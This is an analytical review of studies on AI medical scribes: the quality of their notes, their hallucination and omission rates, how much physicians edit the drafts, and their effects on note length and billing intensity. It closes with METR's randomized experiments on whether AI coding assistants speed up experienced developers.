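Human notes scored higher than AI notes in all five cases, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The gap was widest for a visit about acute low back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes 20.3. The Hospitalist reports that one recording had background noise, one had speakers in masks and two had accented speech, and that noise and masks widened the gap. The back pain visit seems to have been the noisy one. The gap was smaller in other cases. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives average scores of 42.2 for human notes and 34.8 for AI notes for chest pain, and 38.4 and 32.8 for a heart failure follow-up.

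Other researchers have found little difference, or a small advantage for the software. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, ran a scribe silently in five outpatient clinics on Australia's Gold Coast and compared its drafts with the notes doctors wrote for the same 18 appointments. The drafts averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the doctors' notes 34.6. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* tested a scribe made by Suki on 97 recorded visits, for which specialists also wrote notes. The specialists' notes averaged 4.25 out of 5 and the software's 4.20.

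| Comparison | Who wrote the human notes | Raters | AI score, % of maximum | Human score, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans, back pain | Clinicians working from a recording | Six, blinded | 41 | 88 |
| Veterans, chest pain | Same | Six, blinded | 70 | 84 |
| Veterans, heart failure | Same | Six, blinded | 66 | 77 |
| *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* | Specialists working from a recording | Two per note | 84 | 85 |
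| Memon and colleagues | Doctors in their own clinics | One, from the project team | 93 | 86 |

The studies disagree partly because the human notes were written under different conditions. The veterans' note takers worked from a recording, with no patients in front of them or waiting, so they could write better notes than they would in a normal clinic. The Gold Coast notes came from working clinics. The AI drafts there gained most on organisation and thoroughness, which busy doctors tend to skimp on, and scored slightly worse than the doctors on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). The Gold Coast comparison is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to replace hurried notes, but its evidence is thin because one senior clinician on the project team scored all 18 pairs, and the paper describes no blinding.

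Noisy audio explains another part of the Veterans result. A person listening to a noisy recording can guess a half-heard drug name from context and knows when the guess is uncertain. The Hospitalist quotes Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, as saying that scribes tend to "fill gaps with plausible-sounding language". The Veterans result is also an average over 11 products, and the researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting individual vendors' results. A few very poor products could have pulled the average down, so a hospital can't use the average to predict how the product it is considering would perform.

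None of these comparisons scored AI notes after a clinician had edited them. In a clinic, the person reviewing the draft was in the room and could add back much of what the software missed because of noise. The Veterans scores are therefore best read as a measure of how much correction the drafts needed. For the back pain visit, writing a new note would probably have been quicker than correcting the draft.

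### What the quality scales measure

Most of these studies use some version of the PDQI-9, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, on which raters score a note for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and brevity. The original has nine items, but the Veterans researchers used ten, Memon and colleagues based their totals on eight, and the Suki study used eleven. On the ten-item version, *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* reports an average of 36.2 out of 50, with thoroughness scoring lowest. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* cites a score of 48 from Tierney's group at Permanente. Scores for this kind of software range from 20 to 48 on roughly the same scale.

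Each item counts equally, which works well for judging how well a document is written but poorly for judging its safety. If a note invented a penicillin allergy but was otherwise perfect, and raters gave it the lowest mark on accuracy and on freedom from hallucination, it would lose eight points and score 42 out of 50, about the same as the human notes on chest pain.

Raters also disagree about which notes are better. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, cite a 2017 study in which two people rated each of 220 emergency department notes and their scores were almost uncorrelated (0.07). The Suki study reports high agreement in three of its five specialties, but it used a different statistic. Correlation measures whether two raters put the notes in the same order. The Suki study's index, Rwg, measures how close the scores are compared with scores chosen at random. If one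 rater gives a note 4 on some item and the other gives it 5, Rwg for that pair is 0.75, above the study's cut-off of 0.7 for high agreement. Raters who are always one point apart would therefore count as agreeing well, even though the study was trying to detect a difference of 0.05 points between human and AI notes.

Small differences on these scales, including the Gold Coast advantage for AI, are therefore weak evidence. But the 23.5-point gap in the Veterans' back pain case is far too large to be explained by raters' preferences.

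The Wisconsin team, whose randomized trial found less burnout among scribe users, had a language model score notes with a related instrument for judging summaries. Afshar and Baumann report scores out of 5 for 7,966 randomly sampled notes. Comprehensibility averaged 4.99, organisation 4.90, usefulness 4.83, thoroughness 4.57 and accuracy 4.44. The lowest score, 3.97, was for synthesis, which means combining findings into a picture of the patient. Stigmatising language appeared in 12 notes.

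Software can score more notes than a panel of doctors could read, but the scores have no comparison group because the slides give none for notes written without the scribe. The thoroughness scores are probably the least reliable. To notice an omission, a judge has to check whether each point in the conversation reached the note, and a companion paper by Fox and colleagues describes language-model judges as blind to omissions. The accuracy scores varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.93. Because they averaged 4.44 out of a maximum of 5, that much spread means some notes scored far below the rest.

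### How many drafts contain an error

Another way to assess notes, besides grading them, is to count their mistakes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis, to check some of their own AI drafts during a two-month pilot in 2024. The physicians found no significant errors in 337 of the 356 drafts they checked (94.7 percent).

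Physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, and only a 4 or 5 counted as significant. Errors rated 3 included wrongly describing a patient as taking methadone and adding a history of osteoporosis without evidence. Drafts with errors no worse than these are among the 94.7 percent counted as having no significant errors. About a third of the drafts had at least one error rated 1 or higher. Omissions appeared in 18 percent of drafts, invented content in 11.5 percent, and real remarks that the software misattributed or should have left out in 9.3 percent.

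At a rate of 5.3 percent, roughly 400 of the pilot's 7,545 draft notes had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected (between 260 and 620, given the sample size). The physicians may also have missed some errors, because they compared each draft with their memory of the visit, typically about four hours later, and not with a recording.

Fox and colleagues checked AI scribes' notes against transcripts. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. A language model flagged 13,678 possible errors in the notes, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third broke ties. The 618 findings that survived represented perhaps 265 distinct errors, and 31.3 percent of the notes had at least one. Two clinicians, one independent of the study, reviewed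 samples of the surviving findings and upheld 32 of 33.

Two of the three products documented a physical examination for telephone consultations. In one of these consultations, the doctor said aloud that an examination wasn't possible, but the note still described the rash. Some notes also contained invented patient identities, partly because the researchers gave the products no patient record. A connected record would normally supply names and dates, and when the researchers excluded invented ones, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8 percent.

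The measured error rate depends heavily on what the reviewer counts as an error. Fox and colleagues repeated their review on a fifth of the notes with the same models and evidence, but changed the instruction from strict to lenient. The models upheld 9.3 percent of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0 percent under the lenient one, and the share of sampled notes with an error rose from 28 to 97 percent. The physicians at Davis each applied their own standard, which nobody measured, so the similarity between their one-in-three figure for any error and the 31.3 percent from Fox and colleagues is probably a coincidence.

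Human notes also contain errors, so any count of AI errors needs a human baseline. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study whose reviewers found hallucinations in 31 percent of AI notes and in 20 percent of notes that physicians had written for the same encounters. Either physicians invent things in one note out of five, or the reviewers marked ordinary inferences as inventions. Either way, the difference of 11 percentage points is more informative about the scribe than the 31 percent rate.

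### What light editing implies

These error counts all describe drafts. Whether the errors reach the record depends on the physician who signs the note, and the editing data from Davis are the best clue to how carefully physicians read. In the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied word counts, physicians changed a median of 9.0 percent of the words and left 143 notes (14.9 percent) exactly as the software wrote them. Individual physicians changed an average of between 1.9 and 69.3 percent of the words.

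A physician who changes 2 percent of the words may have excellent drafts or may not be reading them, and the edit log looks the same in both cases. The size of an edit also has little to do with its importance. One Davis draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, which a physician could fix by deleting a line, while a doctor may rewrite most of a note only because they dislike its style. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34 percent of the words and family doctors 8 percent, though the two groups rated the quality of their drafts about equally.

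If the untouched notes were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, roughly 0.8 percent of all notes (5.3 percent of 14.9 percent), or around 60 in the two-month pilot, would have entered the record with one uncorrected. The number would be lower if physicians mostly left notes alone because they had read them and found them right, and higher if they often hadn't read them. The estimate also leaves out notes in which the physician fixed one thing and missed another. Data on how editing related to the error ratings would help to narrow the estimate, but Taylor and colleagues don't report it.

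Other studies suggest that clinicians mostly add to drafts. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 AI notes and deleted 2,274. They deleted nothing in at least half of the notes. This fits most audits, which find that omissions are the most common error, but doctors would also produce this pattern if they noticed missing material and skimmed past wrong material. In the Gold Coast study, drafts and final notes had an average word-overlap score of 58 percent across 21 pairs, so a typical final note shared a little over half its words with the draft. Memon and colleagues describe this in their abstract as clinicians accepting 58 percent of outputs without modification, which sounds like 58 of every 100 notes went unedited.

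Clinicians' accounts describe the difficulty of checking an AI scribe's notes, but they don't establish how well clinicians check them. A doctor on the Gold Coast who couldn't remember a whole consultation described "just trusting what it wrote down" and said that checking could take as long as writing the note. Of the 43 staff who answered the survey there, 47 percent had seen the scribe invent content, including drug allergies and blood pressure readings. Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, analysed posts about AI scribes in four Reddit communities for clinicians. The posts suggested that whether errors got through depended on time pressure, how well the scribe connected to the health record and each clinician's checking habits. Such posts probably overrepresent people with very good or very bad experiences,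 and nobody can verify the incidents in them.

Omissions are the hardest errors for a reviewer to catch. A doctor may notice a wrong dose when reading the note, but has to remember a symptom to notice that it is missing. Since the main attraction of a scribe is that the doctor no longer has to hold the visit in mind, the relief clinicians report may come with worse checking, although no study here has tested this.

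### Longer notes and the people who read them

AI scribes can reduce the time doctors spend on documentation while making their notes longer. In the Dutch study by van Linschoten and colleagues, doctors spent 43 seconds less on documentation per consultation, but the section on what the patient reported grew by 15 percent, the assessment by 19 percent and the plan by 57 percent. Only the section for examination findings did not grow, and nearly all the doctors said they had to type that part themselves.

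The plans in the longer notes had 18 percent more separate items, but their length grew much more, so each item took about a third more words. The number of symptoms fell by 20 percent, whereas Castro and colleagues found in Massachusetts that AI notes scored higher for symptoms. The Dutch study counted symptoms of every kind, while Castro and colleagues had a model rate the severity of psychiatric ones, and the notes they compared also differed. Still, the Dutch result suggests that a longer note may leave out something a shorter one would have included.

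*AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a quality improvement study that also found slightly less documentation time and longer notes.

In emergency care, scribes can shorten notes instead. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a Stanford study, found that notes written with a scribe were 690 characters shorter after adjustment, about 6 percent of the usual length there. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* points out that a shorter note could mean efficiency or missing content. Whether a scribe lengthens notes probably depends on what it replaces. Without a scribe, emergency notes at Stanford averaged 11,087 characters, while the check-up notes in Massachusetts averaged 7,932.

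The extra text takes the person who signs the note little effort, because the software writes it, but it gives more to read to whoever opens the chart later, such as the specialist who receives a referral, the nurse returning a call or the covering doctor at the weekend. In Massachusetts, AI-scribed notes were about 5,700 characters, or roughly 950 words, longer than unscribed notes from the same period. Reading all of that takes about four minutes. Colleagues rarely read every line of a check-up note, but one who read just a tenth of the additional text would spend 24 seconds on it, about as much time as the average physician assigned to Nabla saved per note in the UCLA trial. One such reader would cancel out the time saved on that note, and a second would leave the health system with a net loss of time.

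Some readers benefit from longer notes. Twenty patients interviewed during the Wisconsin trial described their notes as more readable and thorough, with clearer next steps. A Gold Coast doctor who used to write minimal letters supporting patients' disability claims now sends a full summary, which is presumably worth the few minutes it takes an assessor to read. Fuller notes can also support higher billing codes, so hospitals may have a financial reason to prefer them.

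None of these studies measured how long later readers spent on the notes, and the usual comparisons would tend to miss that time. When researchers compare adopters with non-adopters in the same health system, both groups read the adopters' longer notes, so the extra reading raises record time in both groups and cancels out. If non-adopters read more of those notes than adopters do, the extra reading adds more to their record time, and the scribe appears to save more time than it does.

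## What AI scribes change in billing

In American medicine, the visit note is also used to justify the bill, so a scribe that writes fuller notes can raise the price of a visit even when the care is the same. Coding intensity is how complex the billed codes make a visit look, and visits that look more complex are paid more. Most studies find that coding intensity rises after clinicians adopt scribes, but it is uncertain how much it rises and whether the higher codes are more accurate.

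### How Medicare prices an office visit

Clinicians bill a visit from an established patient at one of five levels (codes 99211 to 99215) and a visit from a new patient at one of four (99202 to 99205). Higher levels pay more. Since 2021, clinicians have chosen the level by the total time they spend on the patient that day or by the difficulty of their medical decisions. Difficulty depends on the problems they address, the information they review and the risk of the treatment.

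Each code carries relative value units for the physician's work, the practice's overheads and malpractice insurance. Medicare adjusts the units for local costs and multiplies them by a dollar rate, which was about $32.35 in 2025 and is about a dollar higher in 2026. For an established patient, the physician's work alone counts for 1.30 units at level 3, 1.92 at level 4 and 2.80 at level 5, or about $42, $62 and $91 at the 2025 rate. The units for overheads and malpractice insurance also rise with the level.

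Suppose a patient with well-controlled diabetes and high blood pressure comes to renew prescriptions for both, and the doctor reviews both conditions. A hurried note that mentions only the diabetes supports billing the visit at level 3. A scribe's draft that covers both conditions supports level 4, because the billing rules treat managing two stable chronic illnesses with prescription drugs as moderately complex. The fuller note adds $20 to the payment for the physician's work for the same visit.

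Level 4 is the correct code there, and the hurried note would have led to underbilling. But if the blood pressure only came up in conversation and the doctor did nothing about it, a note that lists it as managed overstates the work, even though it could look identical to the accurate note.

In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a set amount per member, which rises with the member's recorded diagnoses. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that a fuller note therefore mainly raises the insurer's income, and that doctors gain only if their contracts give them a share.

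### The San Francisco cohort

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) uses difference-in-differences to compare 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, across 1.2 million visits from January 2023 to April 2025. Each week, adopters billed 1.81 more units than they otherwise would have (interval 0.86 to 2.75) and had 0.80 more visits (0.05 to 1.56). In UCSF's summary, the increases are 5.8 and 2.8 percent. At Medicare's 2025 rate, the extra units are worth $3,044 per physician per year. This is somewhat more than the $167 a month, or about $2,000 a year, that Rotenstein and colleagues estimated across five centres, including UCSF.

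The percentages imply a baseline of about 31 units and 29 visits per week, or 1.1 units per visit. A level 3 visit carries 1.30 units for physician work alone, so the study probably counted only work units. If so, the $3,044 excludes overhead payments from the extra billing.

About half of the gain comes from extra visits, which are clearly more care. The rest comes from an extra 0.04 units per visit (0.02 to 0.07), worth about $1.30. The dispute over coding concerns only this part. The split is rough because the interval for extra visits nearly reaches zero.

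Holmgren and colleagues can't tell what accounts for the 0.04 units, because their data record what physicians billed, not what they did. A physician may have dealt with a second problem, performed a small procedure, or billed level 4 for a kind of visit previously billed as level 3. The regression adjusts for visit length and how ill the patient was, but the illness score comes from diagnoses recorded over the previous year, and a scribe may add to those. If fuller notes make patients appear sicker, the adjustment attributes some of the extra billing to illness and understates the change in coding.

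The share of claims that insurers denied did not change, which is mildly reassuring. UCSF's summary says productivity rose "without compromising documentation quality", but the study did not measure documentation quality. The denial rate would also miss cases where an insurer doubts a level 4 bill and pays it at level 3. The data end in April 2025, before Cigna, a large insurer, began doing this automatically.

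### Larger gains elsewhere

In the working paper *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) report a far larger effect at an academic health network that gave 1,868 physicians Abridge's scribe in stages. Physicians did not know in advance when they would get access, which makes it less likely that they signed up during an unusual month. Once they had access, their monthly work units rose by about 20 percent. They also had five or six more visits a month and billed about three more visits at levels 4 and 5.

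The published numbers don't fit together well. The paper reports an increase of about 35 units from a starting average of 226.8. That is a 15 percent increase, not the 21 percent stated in the paper. The extra visits also don't account for all 35 units. Six more established-patient visits, all at level 5, would add about 17 units, and moving three other visits from level 3 to level 5 would add 4.5. The remaining 13 or so would have to come from procedures, new patients or other services.

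Aslim and colleagues conclude that the shift to higher billing levels reflects the care physicians delivered rather than a rise in coding intensity. They don't test this, for example by checking the codes against recordings. They also attribute the shift partly to physicians now billing at the proper level for visits they used to undercode, which is itself a rise in coding intensity.

Figures from vendors are also high. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of insurers, health systems and technology companies, cites a health system that earned $1,004 more per provider per month after adopting a scribe. That is about $12,000 a year, four times the UCSF estimate. The figure comes from a report that the vendor Suki distributes about the returns from its own products. Riverside Health in Virginia reported 11 percent more work units in a post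 on the website of its vendor, Abridge.

A Massachusetts study found a 12.1 percent rise in financial productivity within 50 days, according to the review *Large Language Models in Surgery*. But remote human scribes reviewed and finalised the AI drafts in that programme (I.M. Matters, 2025), so the gain can't be credited to the software alone.

### Six health systems, 2018 to 2024

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* uses insurance claims to follow six health systems that had publicly announced an AI scribe. The table shows the percentage of visits each system billed at the top two levels and the change in percentage points.

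| System | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 | Change | Established, 2018 | Established, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3 | 64.8 | +13.5 | 59.8 | 67.2 | +7.4 |
| B | 42.9 | 57.6 | +14.7 | 40.9 | 52.7 | +11.8 |
| C | 60.5 | 80.0 | +19.5 | 65.3 | 72.9 | +7.6 |
| D | 44.5 | 63.7 | +19.2 | 50.4 | 60.2 | +9.8 |
| E | 47.5 | 67.0 | +19.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 | +8.0 |
| F | 43.7 | 60.2 | +16.5 | 47.8 | 57.7 | +9.9 |

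Trilliant gives the range for new patients as 12 to 20 points, although the smallest rise in its own figures is 13.5.

The analysis has no comparison group, and Trilliant's earlier national figures suggest that much of the rise of 7 to 12 points among established patients would have happened anyway. Between 2018 and 2023, the share of visits to physicians' offices billed at 99214, the second-highest level, rose nationally from 38.5 to 45.0 percent. The comparison is inexact because the national figures cover one code instead of two and a period one year shorter.

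Trilliant does not report when each health system started using its scribe. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, said in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that the systems did not all start at the same time. Trilliant says adoption sped up only in the last two years or so, so most of the seven-year period came before scribes were common. Comparing each system's coding before and after its start date would be a much better test.

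The 2021 rule change is the most obvious alternative explanation. Until then, a visit's billing level also depended on how fully the clinician documented the patient's history and physical examination. A new-patient visit had to meet the standard on history, examination and decision-making, while an established-patient visit had to meet it on only two of the three. Dropping the history and examination requirements should therefore have raised levels most for new patients, and levels at the six systems did rise most for those patients.

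Trilliant's breakdown by diagnosis gives a rough idea of when the share of visits at the top levels rose. Between 2021 and 2024, with the new rules already in force, the share for new patients rose by less than 10 points in most diagnosis groups, including 6.4 points for circulatory diseases and 4.9 for mental disorders, and fell for eye diseases. The full rise from 2018 was 13.5 to 19.5 points, so perhaps half of it had happened by 2021, when few clinicians had scribes. For established patients, more of the rise came after 2021. Scribes could have contributed to that, but so could clinicians who took a few years to get used to the rules.

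Trilliant concludes that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy across unrelated organisations, but six health systems that earn more from higher codes could all drift towards billing them without coordinating. Trilliant, whose main customers are hospitals, thinks it more likely that scribes are correcting past undercoding. Oakes acknowledges that there isn't hard evidence either way.

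### Wisconsin's audit of diagnosis codes

Afshar and Baumann report that the Wisconsin trial team audited 6,110 notes from all 66 clinicians in the trial. Half of the notes were written with the scribe. The auditors scored from 0 to 10 how well the final billing diagnoses matched the documentation, using professional coders' judgments as the reference. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 (interval 6.76 to 6.98), and the others averaged 5.94 (5.81 to 6.07).

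This is good evidence that the bill and the note agreed better when clinicians used the scribe, but it doesn't show that the note agreed with the visit. If a draft included a condition that nobody had treated, and the clinician billed for it, the note would still score well. The average also combines missing codes with unsupported ones, so the improvement could have raised payments or lowered them. The audit covered diagnosis codes, which explain why the patient came, but not the visit level, which sets the price of an office visit.

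Fuller notes do not always lead to more codes, as the lower number of depression codes at AI-scribed check-ups in Massachusetts showed.

The Wisconsin health system has also saved money without billing more. After it introduced the AI scribe, the number of clinicians using human virtual scribes fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million. That is about $7,900 for each of the 556 clinicians who now have the AI scribe, more than twice the UCSF revenue gain. A health system that never paid for human scribes could not save this way.

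### Insurers' findings in hospital claims

Insurers' most detailed evidence is about hospital stays. Hospitals usually receive a fixed payment per admission, and a secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication can move the admission into a higher-paying category. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), analysts working with the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers examined claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In the 10 percent of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent, compared with a rise from 51.2 to 55.4 percent at the other hospitals.

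The clearest example is anemia from blood loss after childbirth. At the hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent of maternity admissions, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. At the other hospitals, the diagnosis rose only from 7.9 to 8.2 percent. The fast-growing hospitals had started at about half the others' rate, so some of their rise may have been catching up, but they ended about 50 percent above the others. The small rise in transfusions doesn't rule out a larger rise in anemia, since doctors usually treat milder anemia with iron, which the analysts did not count.

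One insurer audited the charts of maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity admissions. Fewer than 20 percent of the cases met clinical criteria for the condition. The insurer had a financial interest in that result and chose one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country, so the rate there is weak evidence about hospitals in general.

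Neither finding shows that AI caused the coding. Wennberg and colleagues rely on the rise coinciding with the spread of AI documentation and coding tools, and they do not compare hospitals with and without such tools. Ambient scribes are also an unlikely cause of this rise. Anemia shows up in a blood test, so software that listens to conversations might well miss it, while software that scans the chart for billable diagnoses would catch it.

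The insurers' totals have the same weakness. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* estimates the nationwide cost at about $2.3 billion, most of it outpatient, but says only that this spending "may be tied" to AI coding. In September 2026 the association estimated $942 million in added costs for its own member plans from 2023 to 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of this came from secondary diagnoses, some of which can rest on a single laboratory value. The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacked context. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that companies selling AI coding tools say they are correcting years of under-documentation.

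### Correct codes can still raise spending

Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash, health policy researchers at the University of Minnesota, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in January 2026 that scribes may increase spending without improving care. They said a fuller note may end up "simply justifying a more lucrative service code for an otherwise identical office visit" (quoted in Becker's, *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*).

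Hospitals answer that the codes reflect the patients. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites older and sicker patients, changed coding rules, and a 5 percent rise between 2019 and 2024 in a standard index of how ill hospital patients are. That index covers inpatients, so it does little to explain office visits. The association makes a stronger point about the insurers' own coding. Medicare's payment advisers reported in 2025 that upcoding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans, which earn more when their members are coded as sicker.

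Much of this argument confuses whether bills are accurate with whether they are higher. If doctors used to leave work they had done out of their notes, accurate notes will raise spending even though patients receive the same care. Oakes gives the example of a visit that used to cost $100 and now costs $130, with the same conversation and treatment. The Wisconsin audit therefore doesn't resolve the insurers' complaint about cost, and a rise in spending doesn't prove overbilling. Patients pay part of the increase, first through their share of the bill and then through premiums.

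The extra spending could benefit patients if better records led to better treatment. Dai and colleagues suggest that doctors who reliably record chronic conditions might manage them earlier. That is plausible, but the billing studies did not measure patients' health.

People disagree less about whether coding intensity has risen. Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson institute, told the Advisory Board (2026), a health care research firm, that investors, insurers and health systems all say in private that scribes are raising it. Because these groups have opposing financial interests, their agreement is stronger evidence than either side's press releases, but it is still testimony and does not show how large the effect is.

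DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) describes a PwC survey of actuaries at 27 health plans, in which nearly 70 percent put AI documentation and coding among their top three cost drivers for 2027. PwC ranked drivers by how far each departed from its past trend. Labour, supplies and the amount of care people use still matter more in dollar terms.

### How insurers have responded

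On October 1, 2025, Cigna began paying many level 4 and 5 claims one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. Aetna Better Health, which runs Medicaid plans, applies similar reviews. The Advisory Board reports that many insurers now single out doctors who bill for an unusually large number of high-level visits, and that the reduction averages about $50 per visit.

An insurer that cut its payment by $50 on just 61 visits a year would cancel the $3,044 gain in the UCSF study. That is slightly more than one visit a week for a doctor with 29 weekly visits. The comparison is rough, because the $3,044 uses Medicare's rates and the $50 comes from insurers' payment programmes, but it suggests that the revenue gain from a scribe could disappear quickly.

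Insurers that cut payments without reading the chart also cut them for doctors whose level 4 visits really were complex. Doctors without a scribe are especially exposed, because they face the cuts without having had the extra revenue. The Peterson institute notes that hospitals without such tools tend to be smaller, more rural and independent. Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn their policies after objections from doctors and state regulators. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict AI-enabled downcoding.

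Participants in the Peterson workshop generally favoured cutting the price of the affected services. This would offset higher coding without accusing anyone of overbilling, but an across-the-board cut would also reduce payments to practices that had gained nothing from higher coding.

### What a nationwide study could add

Nong and Neprash are leading a study of national Medicare claims, due to finish in December 2026. McDill (2026), writing for the University of Minnesota, says it will compare how many patients clinicians see, the levels and diagnoses they bill, and total spending before and after their health systems adopt AI scribes. The researchers also plan to estimate how much of any rise in spending comes from more visits and how much from more intensive coding. The UCSF study could estimate that split only roughly, and for one health system.

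The comparison will be much more informative if it includes health systems that had not yet adopted a scribe. Visits billed at high levels were already becoming more common across the country, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute that trend to scribes. Claims are also unlikely to show which visits a scribe recorded, so low uptake would shrink the measured effect. Medicare data won't show how private insurers have changed what they pay.

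Claims can't show whether a level 4 bill was right, because that depends on what the doctor and patient discussed. Trilliant argues that the scribe's recording makes this easy to check. But the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps audio and transcripts for only 30 days, so an auditor who questioned a claim months later would have just the note. A better test would compare the levels that clinicians billed, with and without a scribe, to levels that professional coders assigned from visit recordings without seeing the notes. The Wisconsin trial had random assignment and professional coders, but visit levels were not among its outcomes.

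## Programming, office work, patient messages and tutoring

Programmers use AI tools to finish tasks sooner, clinicians to answer patients' messages, office staff to get through documents and email, and schools to help students learn. Researchers have checked for the hoped-for gain in all four settings, sometimes with random assignment and sometimes only by asking users.

### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

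The stated benefit of a coding assistant is speed, and in early 2025 most published evidence supported it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, cite two experiments in which programmers finished set exercises 21 and 56 percent faster with AI. In studies of real work, output rose by 14 to 51 percent, measured in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague reviews). But AI can raise all of these without anyone getting more done, for example by writing longer code or splitting one change into several.

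Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI for that task. Because the tasks were listed before this decision, nobody could make AI look good by redefining what counted as a task.

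Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, they had expected a 24 percent reduction, and afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a 39 percent reduction and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

The developers reported how long they spent on each task, and these times, taken together, contradicted their overall impression. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without), so they were not bad at judging time in general. But each developer did a task only once, and so never saw how long it would have taken under the other condition.

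The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The researchers adjusted for this, which reduced the difference to 19 percent.

The team labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings and analysed the 84 hours that passed its quality checks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing instructions to the AI, waiting for answers, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible on screen. They spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions.

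Developers also wrote 47 percent more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. Measuring output by lines of code would therefore have shown a large gain, even though the tool slowed developers down. Some of the extra code may have been useful, because a few developers said AI led them to do more than the task required.

Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and many kept using the study's AI code editor. The researchers considered whether developers were trading speed for ease but found the evidence unclear. If they were, their mistake about time would resemble that of the physicians who felt a scribe had saved them time when their logged time had changed little.

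This result dates from early 2025, when the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models that Anthropic has since replaced several times. The AI also had little to add because the developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the finding to unfamiliar or smaller projects, or to later models.

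### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). Negative numbers in the table mean that tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original group, later experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
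| 47 new developers, later experiment | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these estimates, because developers had become reluctant to work without it. Some declined to take part, although METR paid $50 an hour for work on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

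Holding back the tasks that AI speeds up biases the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. Using AI for everything would save an hour and a half, or 15 percent. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

Abandoned tasks could add to the bias, because a developer who gives up on the longest tasks assigned without AI leaves only quick ones to compare with the AI-assisted work. METR had also cut the hourly pay from $150, which probably put off some people for reasons unrelated to AI. Time had become harder to measure too, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps) was running.

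METR's study was missing enthusiasts, which probably made the tool look worse, whereas the scribe surveys were missing disappointed users, which probably made the tool look better. METR calls its data "very weak evidence" about the size of the change and is redesigning the study.

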